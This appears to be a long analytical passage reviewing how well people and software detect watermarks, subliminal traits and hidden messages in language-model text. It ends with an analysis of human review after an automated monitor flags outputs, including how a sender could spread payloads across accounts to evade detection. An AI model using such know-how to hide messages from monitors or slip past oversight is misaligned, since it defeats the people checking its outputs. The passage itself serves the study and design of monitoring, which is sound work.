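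In a related experiment known as phantom transfer, a teacher that prefers something like the United Kingdom answers ordinary questions, and a language model removes answers that seem to reveal the preference. Feng and colleagues report that people and language models can often still identify the preference from the remaining answers. These data also influence students from a different base model, and several researchers think the remaining hints explain why. If they are right, a trait that passes easily between unrelated models is more likely to have left hints that a reader can find. This isn't a strict rule, though, because Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different models in their own experiments.

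Software with access to the model can find much more in the number lists. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the instruction that would make the model most likely to write a given set of 10,000 lists. Their method identified the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 attempts. For the cat lists, it produced a readable description of an assistant with "a profound love for cats". They also gave GPT-5.4-mini examples from the lists and let it propose instructions over many rounds, with a score for each, but none of its 20 attempts identified the animal.

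This success shows how the number lists differ from Yan and Murawaki's stegotexts. Hu and colleagues measured how badly the model predicted the lists. The average score was 0.410 under the teacher's real instruction and 0.516 under the model's default one. If these scores are in nats per token, as is usual, their difference estimates the KL divergence at about 0.1 nats per token. Some of that may come from changing the instructions at all, rather than from the animal. Even so, a list of 20 tokens would have a divergence of about 2 nats, enough for the limit, √(KL/2), to reach 1 and no longer rule out any level of detection. The lists look meaningless to a reader, but they contain statistical evidence that software could find by comparing them with the right model.

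## Watermarked text and the people who read it

A text watermark is a hidden signal with an openly stated purpose. The company that runs a language model puts a statistical pattern into the model's word choices so that it can later recognize the text as its own. Many people now read watermarked text every day. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that its new Claude models would also watermark their text, days after EU rules began to require providers to mark AI-generated content. Researchers have therefore been able to run much larger studies on watermarks than on secret messages, but most of these studies asked readers which text was better, not which was watermarked.

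### How the key chooses words

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where the next word could be "overcast" or "grey". As in the codes of the previous section, the software chooses between them using a number that only looks random, but here the number depends on a secret key and the last few words, not on a message. The software may pick "overcast" in one sentence and "grey" in another, and neither looks odd. But anyone with the key can repeat the calculation and check whether the word choices match it more often than they would by chance.

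A watermark usually carries very little information. SynthID-Text, the method Google published and Anthropic adapted, conveys only that the watermarking key was used. Nemecek and colleagues note that other watermarks can carry a short message, such as an account identifier, and that a company could also trace texts by giving each customer a different key. Anthropic states that its watermark contains no identifying information, but nobody outside the company can verify this. Reading the text wouldn't help, because it would look equally ordinary with or without that information.

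### Two kinds of watermark

Some watermarks change the model's probabilities. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) studies one that uses a secret key and the preceding text to put part of the vocabulary, typically a quarter, on a "green list" at each step. The watermark multiplies the odds of each green word, relative to every other word not on the list, by e^δ, where δ sets the watermark's strength. If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely and only "overcast" is green, a δ of 4 raises the probability of "overcast" from 50 to 98 percent, which does no harm. But if the right word has a probability of 99 percent and the only alternative is a green word with 1 percent, the same δ raises the wrong word's probability to about 36 percent, and a reader could notice the mistake if the model chose it.

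Other watermarks preserve the model's word probabilities on average. SynthID-Text does this in one of its two modes. The other mode, according to Nature Asia, gives up a little quality for a stronger signal. The software draws several candidate words from the model's usual probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them. In each round, the software uses the key to score every word, and the word with the higher score wins.

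The simplest case has two candidates, one round and two possible words. Take a word with probability p. When the key favours it, it wins unless both draws produce the other word, which gives it a probability of 1 − (1 − p)². When the key favours the other word, it wins only if both draws produce it, with probability p². The key favours each word equally often, so the average is

½[1 − (1 − p)²] + ½p² = p

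In this example, a word's 1 percent chance never rises above 1.99 percent. Real systems use more rounds, which strengthens the key's effect but leaves the average unchanged.

TextSeal, a watermark from Meta, builds on an older rule called Gumbel-max. As Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) explain in *TextSeal*, the software uses the key and the last few words to compute a number R between 0 and 1 for each candidate word, then picks the word with the largest R^(1/p). This also preserves the probabilities. The chance that R^(1/p) is below x is x^p, and the probabilities of all the other words add up to 1 − p, so the word wins with probability

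∫₀¹ p x^(p−1) · x^(1−p) dx = ∫₀¹ p dx = p

These guarantees average over the numbers the key might produce, but the same key and the same preceding words always produce the same numbers, which can cause repetition that readers see. Plain Gumbel-max gives the same answer each time a question is repeated, a problem that Zamir's method avoids, and it can get stuck in a loop when a passage repeats a phrase. Sander and colleagues had a model solve 5,000 mathematics problems with each method and discarded solutions that were malformed, repetitive or wrong. They kept 48.0 percent of the ordinary solutions but only 39.8 percent of those with Gumbel-max, mainly because of loops. They kept 47.0 percent with TextSeal, which switches at random between two keys to reduce looping, and 48.2 percent with SynthID-Text.

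### Ratings from Gemini users

Google ran the largest test of whether a watermark affects how people rate text. According to Science News Explores' *Google now adds watermarks to all its AI-generated content*, the company randomly sent Gemini users' prompts to either the normal chatbot or one that added watermarks. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) puts the total at about 20 million responses. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in how often users gave watermarked and unwatermarked responses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

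The trial covered 20 million responses, but users rate only those they choose to. If they rated one in a thousand, the trial would have about 20,000 ratings, enough to detect a difference of one or two percentage points in the share of thumbs-up. Each user also saw a single answer, with no unmarked version beside it and no reason to think about watermarks.

Nemecek and colleagues add that Google ran the trial itself, published only aggregate results and tested only the mode that preserves the probabilities. In that mode, users should in theory rate the two kinds of answer equally. The trial is therefore good evidence that the software worked as intended for millions of real requests, but it shows little about how perceptive the users were. Google's researchers also ran a smaller study in which people compared answers side by side and, according to Anthropic, saw no difference in quality.

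### Six thousand pairs of answers

In Meta's study of TextSeal, Sander and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to answer 6,000 questions twice, once with the watermark and once without. They told the model to answer in 50 to 150 words of plain prose. Three annotators then read each pair without knowing which answer had the watermark. All had postgraduate education, native-level command of the language and at least two years of experience. They could prefer either answer, or call the two equally good or equally bad.

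The researchers went by the majority of the three votes and counted a pair as a tie if all three differed. They also tested how often software with the key could recognize the watermarked responses while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of unmarked ones:

| Language | Watermarked answer preferred | Ordinary answer preferred | Ties | Net preference for watermark | Recognized with the key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
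| English | 124 | 146 | 1,730 | −1.1% | 53.6% |
| Arabic | 201 | 181 | 618 | +2.0% | 83.3% |
| Chinese | 84 | 74 | 842 | +1.0% | 79.5% |
| Hindi | 91 | 89 | 820 | +0.2% | 59.0% |
| Japanese | 143 | 130 | 727 | +1.3% | 51.0% |
| All | 643 | 620 | 4,737 | +0.38% | 63.3% |

A result this close to zero could still come from a study too small to find a real difference. Sander and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out a difference of 5 percentage points or more in either direction. The data ruled it out overall, with a 90 percent confidence interval from −0.6 to +1.4 points, and for every language except Arabic (p = 0.062), where the interval reached +5.2 points. But the Arabic readers slightly preferred the watermarked answers, so this result doesn't suggest that the watermark made the answers worse.

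The 5-point margin is generous because only 21 percent of the pairs had a winner. If ordinary answers had won 62 percent of those pairs, the net difference would have been right at the margin. The confidence interval is stronger evidence than passing the test, because it implies that ordinary answers won at most about 51 percent of the pairs that had a winner.

Sander and colleagues go too far in treating ties as direct evidence that annotators couldn't distinguish the two answers. Two answers to the same question can differ in nearly every sentence and still be equally good or equally bad, which is how the annotators judged 1,157 of the pairs. Another 706 ties came from pairs on which the three annotators all disagreed. Having the same people also compare pairs of unwatermarked answers would have shown how many ties to expect without a watermark.

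Nemecek and colleagues included such a control in a test of SynthID-Text, but the judge was a language model. They used two open models to generate a watermarked answer and two ordinary answers to each of 500 questions. The judge called most pairs a tie. The watermarked answers had an overall win rate of 50.1 percent for one model and 51.5 percent for the other, where 50 percent would mean no preference. On the researchers' other measures, adding the watermark changed the text no more than running the ordinary model again with different random numbers.

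In contrast, an older paper, *New Evaluation Metrics Capture Quality Degradation due to LLM Watermarking* (2023), reports that a GPT judge preferred ordinary text 67.5 percent of the time and text from another supposedly distortion-free watermark 25.3 percent of the time. The judge often cited a lack of coherence and depth in the watermarked text. A watermark that preserved the distribution of whole answers couldn't cause so large a gap. Either this one fell short of its guarantee in practice, perhaps through repetition, or the two sets of texts differed in some other way. Software that uses a watermark labeled "distortion-free" therefore still needs to be tested.

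### Watermarks that made the text worse

People notice when a watermark is strong enough to damage the writing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues asked nine graduate students in computer science to choose the better of two answers to questions from a Reddit forum. They set the watermark's strength, δ, to 4, twice the value in their main experiments, and kept only pairs in which the watermark was clearly detectable with the key. The students preferred the unmarked answer in 109 of 177 ratings, or 61.6 percent, with a margin of error of about 7 points.

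That is a modest majority for a watermark this strong. The students had to pick one of the answers, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Meta's study, where most pairs ended in a tie. *Topic-Based Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that with a weaker setting, a δ of 2, people rated one model's text 0.12 to 0.28 points lower on five measures of quality when it had a watermark. They rated a newer model's watermarked text about the same as its unwatermarked text, or slightly higher.

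Older watermarks that altered finished sentences had the same weakness as the word-swapping programs Lunabel and T-Lex. In *Adversarial Watermarking Transformer* (2020), six judges rated sentences from 0 to 5 for naturalness and correctness. Unmarked sentences averaged 4.65, sentences with swapped synonyms 3.42, and sentences altered by a neural network trained to make less conspicuous changes 4.5. Swapping synonyms lowered the ratings by about 1.3 standard deviations, and the network's changes lowered them by about 0.2.

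### Preference is not detection

Readers who prefer one kind of text must have perceived some difference, but they can also perceive a difference without preferring either kind. Suppose a watermark made a model always write "grey" and never "overcast". Few readers would think the text better or worse, but anyone who knew about the pattern could use it to pick out watermarked texts. Preferences can also cancel out if some readers like a change and others dislike it.

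Readers can prefer one text to another without knowing how either was produced. The avid readers in Ferstler and colleagues' study preferred human translations about two thirds of the time, yet they could hardly tell which translation was the machine's. The students in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' study may likewise have thought some answers were worse without noticing that they were watermarked.

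Failure in a detection task is stronger evidence that the text contains no clue, because people looking for the watermark can use anything they notice, including poor quality. It still isn't proof. The Czech participants improved only if they learned the right answer after each pair, so people may fail because they don't know which differences matter.

### A quiz about watermarks

The only test here that asked people to find the watermark is an informal online quiz, which the blogger Sean Goedecke describes in *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text*. An open model from Alibaba answered ten questions three times each, and one of the three answers to each question had a SynthID-Text watermark. Visitors had to pick the watermarked answer to each question and saw their score only at the end. Guessing gives an average score of 3.33 out of 10.

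The first 278 people averaged 3.92 correct answers out of ten, slightly better than guessing, but Goedecke noticed that the watermarked answer was option A in six of the questions. Fifty-one people scored exactly 6, about 35 more than guessing would produce, so perhaps one participant in eight clicked A every time. After Goedecke shuffled the answers, 73 new participants averaged 3.4.

After about 4,700 people had taken the quiz, the average was 3.44. That is almost five standard errors above the 3.33 expected from guessing, too large a difference to be luck. Goedecke again blames people who clicked A every time, which now scored 4 points. If one in eight did so and everyone else guessed, the average would be about 3.42, close to the observed figure. Even if the whole excess came from real skill, d′ would be only about 0.04.

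Some commenters who scored 7 or 8 believed they had worked out how to recognize the watermark. But about 2 percent of people who guess will score at least 7, which is more than 90 people out of 4,700. Goedecke would have had to test the commenters again on new answers to find out whether any of them had a real method.

The quiz is weak evidence about what a trained and motivated reader could do. Goedecke inferred the scores from visits to the result pages, which anyone could have inflated, and many participants came from LinkedIn and the technology forum Hacker News. Participants had nothing to gain from a good score, and they all judged the same ten watermarked answers, but they always had two unmarked answers to the same question for comparison. The results do match the mathematical prediction for a watermark that preserves the probabilities.

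### Why the key works

Someone with the key can have much stronger evidence of a watermark than someone who only reads the text. In the simple tournament described earlier, suppose that a text contains 100 places where two words, such as "overcast" and "grey", were equally likely and the key favoured one of them. A reader without the key finds each word about half the time, as in any other text, but software with the key can count how often the favoured word appears. That count should be about 50 in text without the watermark, with a standard deviation of 5, and about 75 in watermarked text, which is five standard deviations higher.

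Without the key, a watermarked answer has the same probability as an ordinary one, so the limit on every judge from the previous section applies to the reader too. The limit no longer applies once the key is known, because the probabilities then differ. Kirchenbauer and colleagues make the related point that even a small change can be detected because it follows a simple, known rule.

Their green-list method shows how small. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each step, the test statistic for a text of T tokens with G green ones is

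z = (G − T/4) / √(3T/16)

Suppose the watermark is so weak that green words make up 30 percent of the text instead of 25. In 1,200 tokens, the software would count about 360 green words instead of 300, giving a z of 4. Unmarked text reaches that score only about 3 times in 100,000. No reader could notice this excess, because the green list changes at every word, so a word that is green in one sentence may not be green in the next.

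In Meta's study, annotators couldn't tell watermarked responses from unwatermarked ones by their quality, but software with the key detected 63.3 percent of the watermarked responses with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, or a d′ of about 3.4. Software detects watermarks more reliably in longer passages. Allowing a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, Nemecek and colleagues detected 39 percent of SynthID-Text's watermarks in 200-token passages and 56 to 59 percent in 400-token passages.

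Most readers have no access to such a test. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes the company's detector as a private preview open to eligible organizations, such as regulators, news media and researchers, and to some business customers.

Even a detector that has the key works poorly when the model has few choices to make. Nemecek and colleagues' detector did barely better than chance on computer code, partly because the samples were short and the next token was often nearly certain. Between 25 and 31 percent of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark.

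## Why the experiments disagree

In most of these experiments, people did little better than guessing, but one is a clear exception. Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) report in *TrojanStego* that three annotators who knew that some outputs came from an altered model were right on about 80 percent of single outputs and 86 to 91 percent of pairs, helped by odd spelling and capital letters. They still write in the abstract that such models "can evade human detection". They point out that ordinary users would be unlikely to expect altered outputs, but they tested only annotators they had warned.

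The experiments differ in nearly everything that could affect the result:

| Study | Comparison text | Embedding rate | Judges | What they were told | Task | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grosvald and Orgun (Lunabel) | Human originals | Several swapped words | 31 students | Nothing | Rate naturalness | 0.97 of 7 points lower; d′ about 0.7 |
| Wilson | Human tweets, same account | 4 bits per tweet | 20 students and staff | How the system works | Pick 10 of 20 | 51.5% found; d′ below 0.1 |
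| Lagarde | Human tweets | 1 bit per word | 49 people | Some tweets are generated | Real or generated? | 60% right; d′ about 0.5 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Journalists' sentences | 1 to 5 bits per word | Crowd workers | Nothing about messages | Likely next sentence? | No clear gap at 1 bit, fewer accepted at higher rates |
| Shen and colleagues | Journalists' sentences | Over 4 bits per word | Crowd workers | Nothing about messages | Likely next sentence? | 51% accepted against 67%; d′ about 0.4 |
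| Yang and Ling | Same model | 1.45 bits per word | Crowd workers | Nothing about messages | Pick the better story | 46% chose stegotext, 41% ordinary text |
| Yan and Murawaki | Same model (probably) | Up to 5.9 bits per token | 3 evaluators | Some texts hide information | Hidden information or not? | 47 to 51% right; d′ about 0 |
| Meier and colleagues | Same model, unaltered | 32 bits per answer | 3 annotators, majority vote | Some outputs are altered | Judge singles and pairs | 79 to 91% right; d′ about 1.5 to 1.9 |
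| Kirchenbauer and colleagues | Same model | Strong watermark | 9 graduate students | To judge quality | Pick the better answer | 61.6% chose unmarked text |
| Sander and colleagues | Same model | Watermark | 3 annotators | To judge quality | Pick the better answer or a tie | 643 against 620, with 4,737 ties |
| Goedecke | Same model | Watermark | About 4,700 visitors | One answer in three has a watermark | Pick it | 3.44 of 10; d′ at most 0.04 |

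### Visible damage and the comparison text

The embedding rate explains little of the disagreement. Yan and Murawaki's evaluators read the densest stegotext in the table, Wilson's judges read tweets carrying only 4 bits each, and both groups were right about half the time. A higher rate helps a reader detect the message only if it makes the writing worse, as it did with the methods that Ziegler and colleagues tested.

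Visible damage to the text explains much more of the disagreement. Lunabel's texts contained wrong words, the watermark that Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested was strong enough to spoil some answers, and the altered outputs in Meier and colleagues' study contained misspellings. People noticed a difference in all three cases, but they noticed almost nothing when someone had repaired the wording or when the code preserved the model's probabilities.

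One set of ratings comes close to separating the effect of hiding a payload from the effect of limiting the text the model can use. *Anchored Sliding Window* reports a study in which people rated the fluency of stegotext, and Wizwand's benchmark page *Text Fluency Evaluation on Human Evaluation (test)* lists what appear to be the scores. Ordinary text scored 3.12, and stegotext scored 3.04 when the model could use everything written so far. Two methods that let the model use only part of the earlier text scored 2.56 and 1.88. If these figures are right, hiding a payload barely reduced fluency, while limiting the text the model could use reduced it a lot.

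The choice of comparison text matters because it can introduce differences unrelated to the hidden message. Lagarde's participants and Shen and colleagues' workers compared machine-written stegotext with human writing, so they could succeed just by recognizing bad machine prose. Wilson's judges didn't have this clue because every tweet began as human writing. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026) notes that the same caution about comparison text applies to software.

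The kind of human writing used for comparison can also change the result. For *Frustratingly Easy Edit-based Linguistic Steganography with a Masked Language Model*, the researchers first had GPT-2 continue news stories, as Ziegler and colleagues had done. Software separated GPT-2's continuations from real news so easily that the researchers switched to general web text. They suspected that GPT-2, which had learned from web pages, didn't write like a news reporter. Shen and colleagues used news stories from the same collection, so some of their 16-point gap may reflect this mismatch.

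Using the same model for both kinds of text removes most of these clues, but not all. Answers from Meier and colleagues' fully retrained Llama model averaged about 147 tokens, compared with 235 for the unaltered one. For their other model, the averages were 70 and 176. If the annotators saw texts with such different lengths, some of their success may have come from length rather than wording. Abrupt endings, which Yan and colleagues describe as usual in current experiments, could also inflate judges' scores.

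### What a warning changes

Warning judges about hidden messages can't help them if the text contains no signs they could notice. Wilson's judges knew roughly how CoverTweet worked, and Yan and Murawaki's evaluators knew that some texts hid information, yet neither group did measurably better than chance. Goedecke's visitors also knew what they were looking for.

Without a warning, people attribute flaws in the text to the wrong cause. Readers on the newsgroups noticed Lunabel's strange English, but they blamed the writer's language skills or a translation service. Meier and colleagues' annotators saw smaller flaws and drew the right conclusion, probably because their instructions told them to look for unusual word choices and unnatural phrasing. The instructions also warned that any share of the outputs, from none to all, might be altered, so the annotators couldn't just flag half of them.

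This comparison is suggestive, but the two experiments differed in much more than the warning. A proper test would give the same damaged texts to two randomly chosen groups and warn only one. None of the experiments in the table did this. The closest evidence is the small study in Ramos's review, in which a warning helped people recognize that their conversation partner was a machine, but that study didn't test for hidden messages.

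### One text, two texts or many

Showing judges two texts at once raises their accuracy even if they are no better at noticing differences. A judge with a d′ of 1.65 and no bias towards either answer should be right on about 80 percent of single texts and 88 percent of pairs. Meier and colleagues' figures fit this almost exactly, so most of the improvement from 80 percent to around 90 seems to come from the test format.

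The percentages also measure the majority vote of three annotators. If the annotators made mistakes independently, each was right on only about 71 percent of single outputs. If they tended to make the same mistakes, which is likely when all three look for misspellings, each was right on closer to 80 percent. A lone reviewer's accuracy is probably in that range.

Ziegler and colleagues avoided showing people two continuations of the same paragraph because they reasoned that a real reader would have only one text and would have to decide whether it felt out of place. That design is right for estimating how well a reviewer would do, but showing both continuations is better for finding out whether people can perceive any difference.

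None of the human judges in the table gave a single verdict on a whole large batch of texts. Software became much more accurate when it judged batches, so the human results and the best software results measure performance on different tasks.

### How precise the null results are

An experiment that finds no difference is informative only if it would have detected a difference worth caring about. Wilson's judges found 515 of 1,000 stegotexts. If every verdict counts as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for their true hit rate is

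0.515 ± 1.96 × √(0.515 × 0.485 / 1,000) ≈ 0.515 ± 0.031

or about 48 to 55 percent. Because each judge had to pick exactly half the tweets, a hit rate of 55 percent would mean a false-alarm rate of 45 percent and a d′ of 0.25. The experiment therefore rules out anything like the ability of Lagarde's participants, but not a slight one.

The interval is approximate. Accounting for the fact that judges had to choose half the tweets would narrow it to about 49 to 54 percent, but accounting for the false clues that several judges shared would widen it again.

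Yan and Murawaki's test is less precise for any single model. With 500 independent judgements, an accuracy near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 4.4 points. The evaluators' 50.6 percent on Llama-2-7B is therefore compatible with a true accuracy as high as 55 percent, the same upper limit as in Wilson's experiment. The combined result for all three models is compatible with a true accuracy of at most about 51 percent.

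These margins account for chance in the judges' verdicts but not in which judges were chosen. Suppose that one person in twenty could reliably spot CoverTweet's changes. A random group of 20 judges would still include no such person 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), and a group of three would include none 86 percent of the time. Wilson's experiment is therefore fairly good evidence about typical readers but weak evidence that skilled readers don't exist. With ordinary machine-written text, Russell and colleagues found most of their experts only by looking for them. Looking for skilled readers would be pointless against Yan and Murawaki's code, however.

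### What it would take to pool weak judgements

Suppose Wilson's figure of 51.5 percent reflects a real ability. In principle, a reviewer could make up for its weakness by judging many texts from one source, such as a single account, and combining the results. With a hit rate of 51.5 percent and a false-alarm rate of 48.5 percent,

d′ = z(0.515) − z(0.485) ≈ 0.075

To wrongly accuse only 5 percent of innocent sources and miss only 5 percent of guilty ones, the combined d′ has to reach 2 × 1.645, or 3.29. It grows with the square root of the number of independent judgements, so

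n = (3.29 / 0.075)² ≈ 1,900

Wilson's judges took 36 seconds per tweet. At that rate, a judge would need about 19 hours to read the roughly 1,900 tweets required for a verdict on one account. A sender hiding 4 bits in every tweet would have sent about 7,600 bits in those tweets, or about 950 characters of plain text.

This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the reviewer grades their suspicion of each text on a fine scale and that the sender hides something in every text. If the reviewer only writes down "suspicious" or "innocent", each judgement carries less information, and the number of texts needed rises to about 3,000. A guilty source would then average 1,545 "suspicious" verdicts and an innocent one 1,455, so the reviewer would also have to know very accurately how often they suspect ordinary text. If the sender hides something in only half the texts, the average difference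 halves and the reviewer needs about four times as many texts.

The hardest condition to meet is that errors be independent. A reviewer who believes that mixing "you" and "u" is a sign of a program will make the same mistake every time a human author does it. Reading more of that author's tweets makes the reviewer more confident but no more accurate. Asking 1,900 people about one tweet has the same problem if they share the belief.

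### How often researchers ask people

Better experiments could settle several of these questions. But most of the 95 papers in Yan and colleagues' survey include no human evaluation, even though 36 date from 2025 or later, and most don't use a language model as a judge either. Yan and colleagues also note that a mathematical guarantee about the model's own output doesn't ensure that a text will go unnoticed in a realistic setting.

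When researchers do ask people, they usually ask them to rate the text's quality. The survey lists human evaluation of fluency, naturalness and logic among measures of text quality rather than tests of detection. Meier and colleagues note that the field has no standard measure of whether people can detect hidden information.

Recent papers follow this pattern. *TI-StegoAlign* reports automatic scores and a careful study in which ten people rated fluency, coherence and faithfulness to a reference text on five-point scales. They didn't know which method had produced each text, and the researchers sampled 50 outputs per method from each subject area. But the raters saw the reference text beside each stegotext, which a reviewer wouldn't have, and nobody asked them whether they suspected anything.

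*Auto-Stega* (2025) comes closer to a useful test. Five people rated fluency, coherence and relevance on sheets that mixed stegotexts with covertexts, but the researchers analysed only the scores for stegotexts. High scores show that people liked the text, but without the covertext scores, readers can't calculate how well the ratings separated the two kinds.

### Language models in place of human judges

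Some researchers use a language model as the judge instead of people because it costs less and its results are easier to reproduce. For hidden messages, Yan and colleagues overstate how closely models match people when they describe both kinds of judge as giving "human or near-human perceptual assessments".

Lin and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to simulate human evaluation when they compared stegotext with real film reviews, but they asked it only about quality. GPT-3.5 chose the stegotext more often for relevance and for being engaging (ratios of 1.20 and 1.16), but the real sentence more often for making sense (0.79). These differences almost disappear in the average ratio of 1.05 in favour of the stegotext. Without ties, a ratio of 0.79 means that GPT-3.5 chose the stegotext in about 44 percent of pairs. With 10,000 pairs, the margin of error is only about 1 percentage point, so GPT-3.5 did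 distinguish the stegotext from the real reviews.

*OD-Stega* (2024) tested something closer to suspicion. The researchers told GPT-4 to imitate a human evaluator and judge whether each of several hundred stegotexts was likely to have been written by a human. They counted the texts that passed as free of hidden messages, so the test equates machine authorship with carrying a hidden message.

Asking the right question wouldn't fully solve the problem, because models and people notice different things. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, recognizes machine-written text far better than most people do. Telling a model to imitate a person doesn't give it that person's blind spots. Ten thousand verdicts from GPT-3.5 also all come from one judge, so they measure its preferences precisely but don't show how much people vary. To find out whether a model can stand in for human reviewers, researchers would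 have to give the model and the reviewers the same texts and the same question about hidden messages, then compare their hit rates and false-alarm rates. Lin and colleagues couldn't make this comparison because they had no people judge their pairs.

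## What a reviewer adds after an automated flag, in numbers

The judges in most of these experiments saw roughly as many stegotexts as covertexts. Among flagged outputs, the share of stegotexts depends on the base rate and the monitor. Suppose a model writes 100,000 outputs and 100 of them carry a payload. A monitor catches 80 of these and wrongly flags 999 of the other 99,900, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. This is a good monitor, with a d′ of about 3.2, but only 80 of its 1,079 flags (7.4 percent) are correct.

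In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made the same point about software that watches computer systems for intruders. When attacks are rare, the false-alarm rate limits how often an alarm is right. If the monitor in the example wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of innocent outputs instead of 1 percent, 44 percent of its flags would be right, and it would still catch the same 80 cases.

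### Confirming and clearing flags

The monitor now sends all 1,079 flagged outputs to a person who can only confirm or clear each flag. The table compares a reviewer who guesses, one who has the slight edge that Wilson's judges may have had with tweets, and one who does about as well as Meier and colleagues' annotators did on single outputs.

| Reviewer | Real cases confirmed | Innocent outputs confirmed | Real cases among the confirmed | Real cases among the cleared |
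| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guesses | 40 | 500 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 51.5% hits, 48.5% false alarms | 41 | 485 | 7.8% | 7.0% |
| 80% hits, 20% false alarms | 64 | 200 | 24% | 2.0% |

The guessing reviewer halves the number of flags but wrongly clears 40 real cases, about the same result as deleting every second flag. At the speed of Wilson's judges, this review would take almost 11 hours. The reviewer with the slight edge does hardly any better. The third reviewer makes a real difference, since a flag they confirm is about twelve times as likely to be right as one they clear. However, they still wrongly clear 16 of the 80 real cases the monitor caught.

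A simple rule gives all of these figures. If the flagged outputs include R real cases and I innocent ones, a reviewer with hit rate h and false-alarm rate f confirms hR real cases and fI innocent ones. The odds that a confirmed flag is right are therefore

hR / fI = (h/f) × (R/I)

A reviewer who confirms a flag multiplies the odds that the text carries a hidden message by h/f, where h is the reviewer's hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate. A reviewer who clears the flag multiplies them by (1 − h)/(1 − f). The odds before review are 80 to 999. If the reviewer has a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, confirmation multiplies the odds by 4, which raises them to 320 to 999, a probability of 24 percent. With Wilson's figures, the multiplier is 1.06. A reviewer who guesses has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so the multiplier is exactly 1, however often they say "suspicious".

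For half of the confirmed flags to be right, the multiplier would have to be 999/80, or about 12.5. A reviewer with an 80 percent hit rate could then wrongly confirm at most 6.4 percent of the innocent outputs, which requires a d′ of about 2.4. None of the human judges of hidden messages came close to that d′.

The review also can't raise the number of cases caught, because 80h is never more than 80. Doctors face the same limit when they diagnose a disease only if two tests in a row are positive, because a patient whom the first test misses never gets the second. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, call this requirement the AND rule and note that it can't detect more cases than a single test.

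If the monitor produces a score, its operator could also reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for a flag, so a reviewer's contribution should be measured against that alternative. Under the bell-curve assumption behind d′, a threshold that still caught 64 cases would wrongly flag about 250 innocent outputs. The best reviewer in the table leaves 200, only about 50 fewer. A threshold that caught 40 cases would leave about 30 false alarms, compared with the guessing reviewer's 500. These figures depend on the extreme ends of the curves, where real scores may behave differently.

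### When the reviewer and the monitor use the same cues

The rule holds only if h and f describe the reviewer's performance on flagged outputs. Experiments usually measure performance on a general mixture of outputs, where it can be very different.

Suppose the monitor and the reviewer both react to odd spelling. The reviewer may suspect only 20 percent of innocent outputs in general, but odd spelling is unusually common among the 999 innocent outputs that reach them. If the reviewer wrongly confirms 60 percent of those 999 and correctly confirms 90 percent of the real cases, the multiplier is 1.5 instead of 4, and only 11 percent of the confirmed flags are right. A reviewer who used exactly the monitor's cues and threshold would confirm every flag and add nothing.

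Fanshawe and colleagues give real data on this effect from patients who took the same bowel cancer test twice. Of 1,299 patients without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time. The second test was positive for 8.5 percent of all cancer-free patients, so if the errors were independent, about 11 of the 129 would have tested positive again, but 63 did. A second positive result multiplied the odds of cancer by about 1.8, compared with about 9 if the errors were independent. Only ten patients had cancer, so the hit rates are rough, but most of the drop from 9 to 1.8 comes from the repeated false alarms.

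Adding reviewers raises the same problem. If two reviewers each confirm 80 percent of real cases and 20 percent of innocent ones, requiring both to confirm a flag would multiply the odds of a hidden message by 16, provided their errors were independent. They would keep 51 real cases and 40 innocent ones. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* relies on the same assumption to show that repeating a weak test eventually gives an accurate diagnosis, but reviewers who share a false belief don't make independent errors.

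### Reading outputs the monitor did not flag

Reviewers who also read unflagged outputs could find some of the 20 cases the monitor missed, but those cases are spread over 98,921 outputs, about one in 5,000. A reviewer who reads a random 1,000 of these outputs has only about a one in five chance of encountering a payload. With a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, the reviewer will also suspect about 200 innocent outputs. Reading all 98,921 would recover 16 cases and produce nearly 20,000 false suspicions.

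This gets worse when the reviewer relies on the same cues as the monitor. According to *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, when two tests tend to agree, the second detects a smaller share of the real cases that the first missed. Such a reviewer would probably miss the same stegotexts as the monitor.

Sampling unflagged outputs is more useful for measuring the reviewer. Almost all of these outputs are innocent, so if someone mixes some into the reviewer's queue without labels, the share the reviewer calls suspicious is very close to their false-alarm rate on ordinary text. Their false-alarm rate on wrongly flagged text can still be higher.

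Measuring the monitor's accuracy is harder. Fanshawe and colleagues warn that estimates of a test's accuracy are biased if only the people who test positive get a definite diagnosis. Here the sample contains too few hidden messages, and the reviewer's verdicts are too unreliable, to show how many cases the monitor misses. Planting texts with known hidden messages among the outputs would measure this directly, at least for the encoding methods used in the planted texts.

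### Other outputs from the same source

A reviewer who sees one text at a time doesn't use information about which accounts the flags come from. Suppose 1,000 accounts each received 100 of the outputs, and all 100 payloads went to one account. That account would have about 80 flags and each of the others about one, so anyone could identify it from the counts without reading the texts.

A more careful sender would spread the payloads across accounts. *Steganographer Identification* (2019) treats this choice as critical for avoiding detection. If ten accounts each received 10 payloads among their 100 outputs, each would have about 9 flags. That many would still stand out if false alarms were independent. But a user who often asks for unusual poems or abbreviations could collect many false alarms, so a high count is only a reason to look closer.

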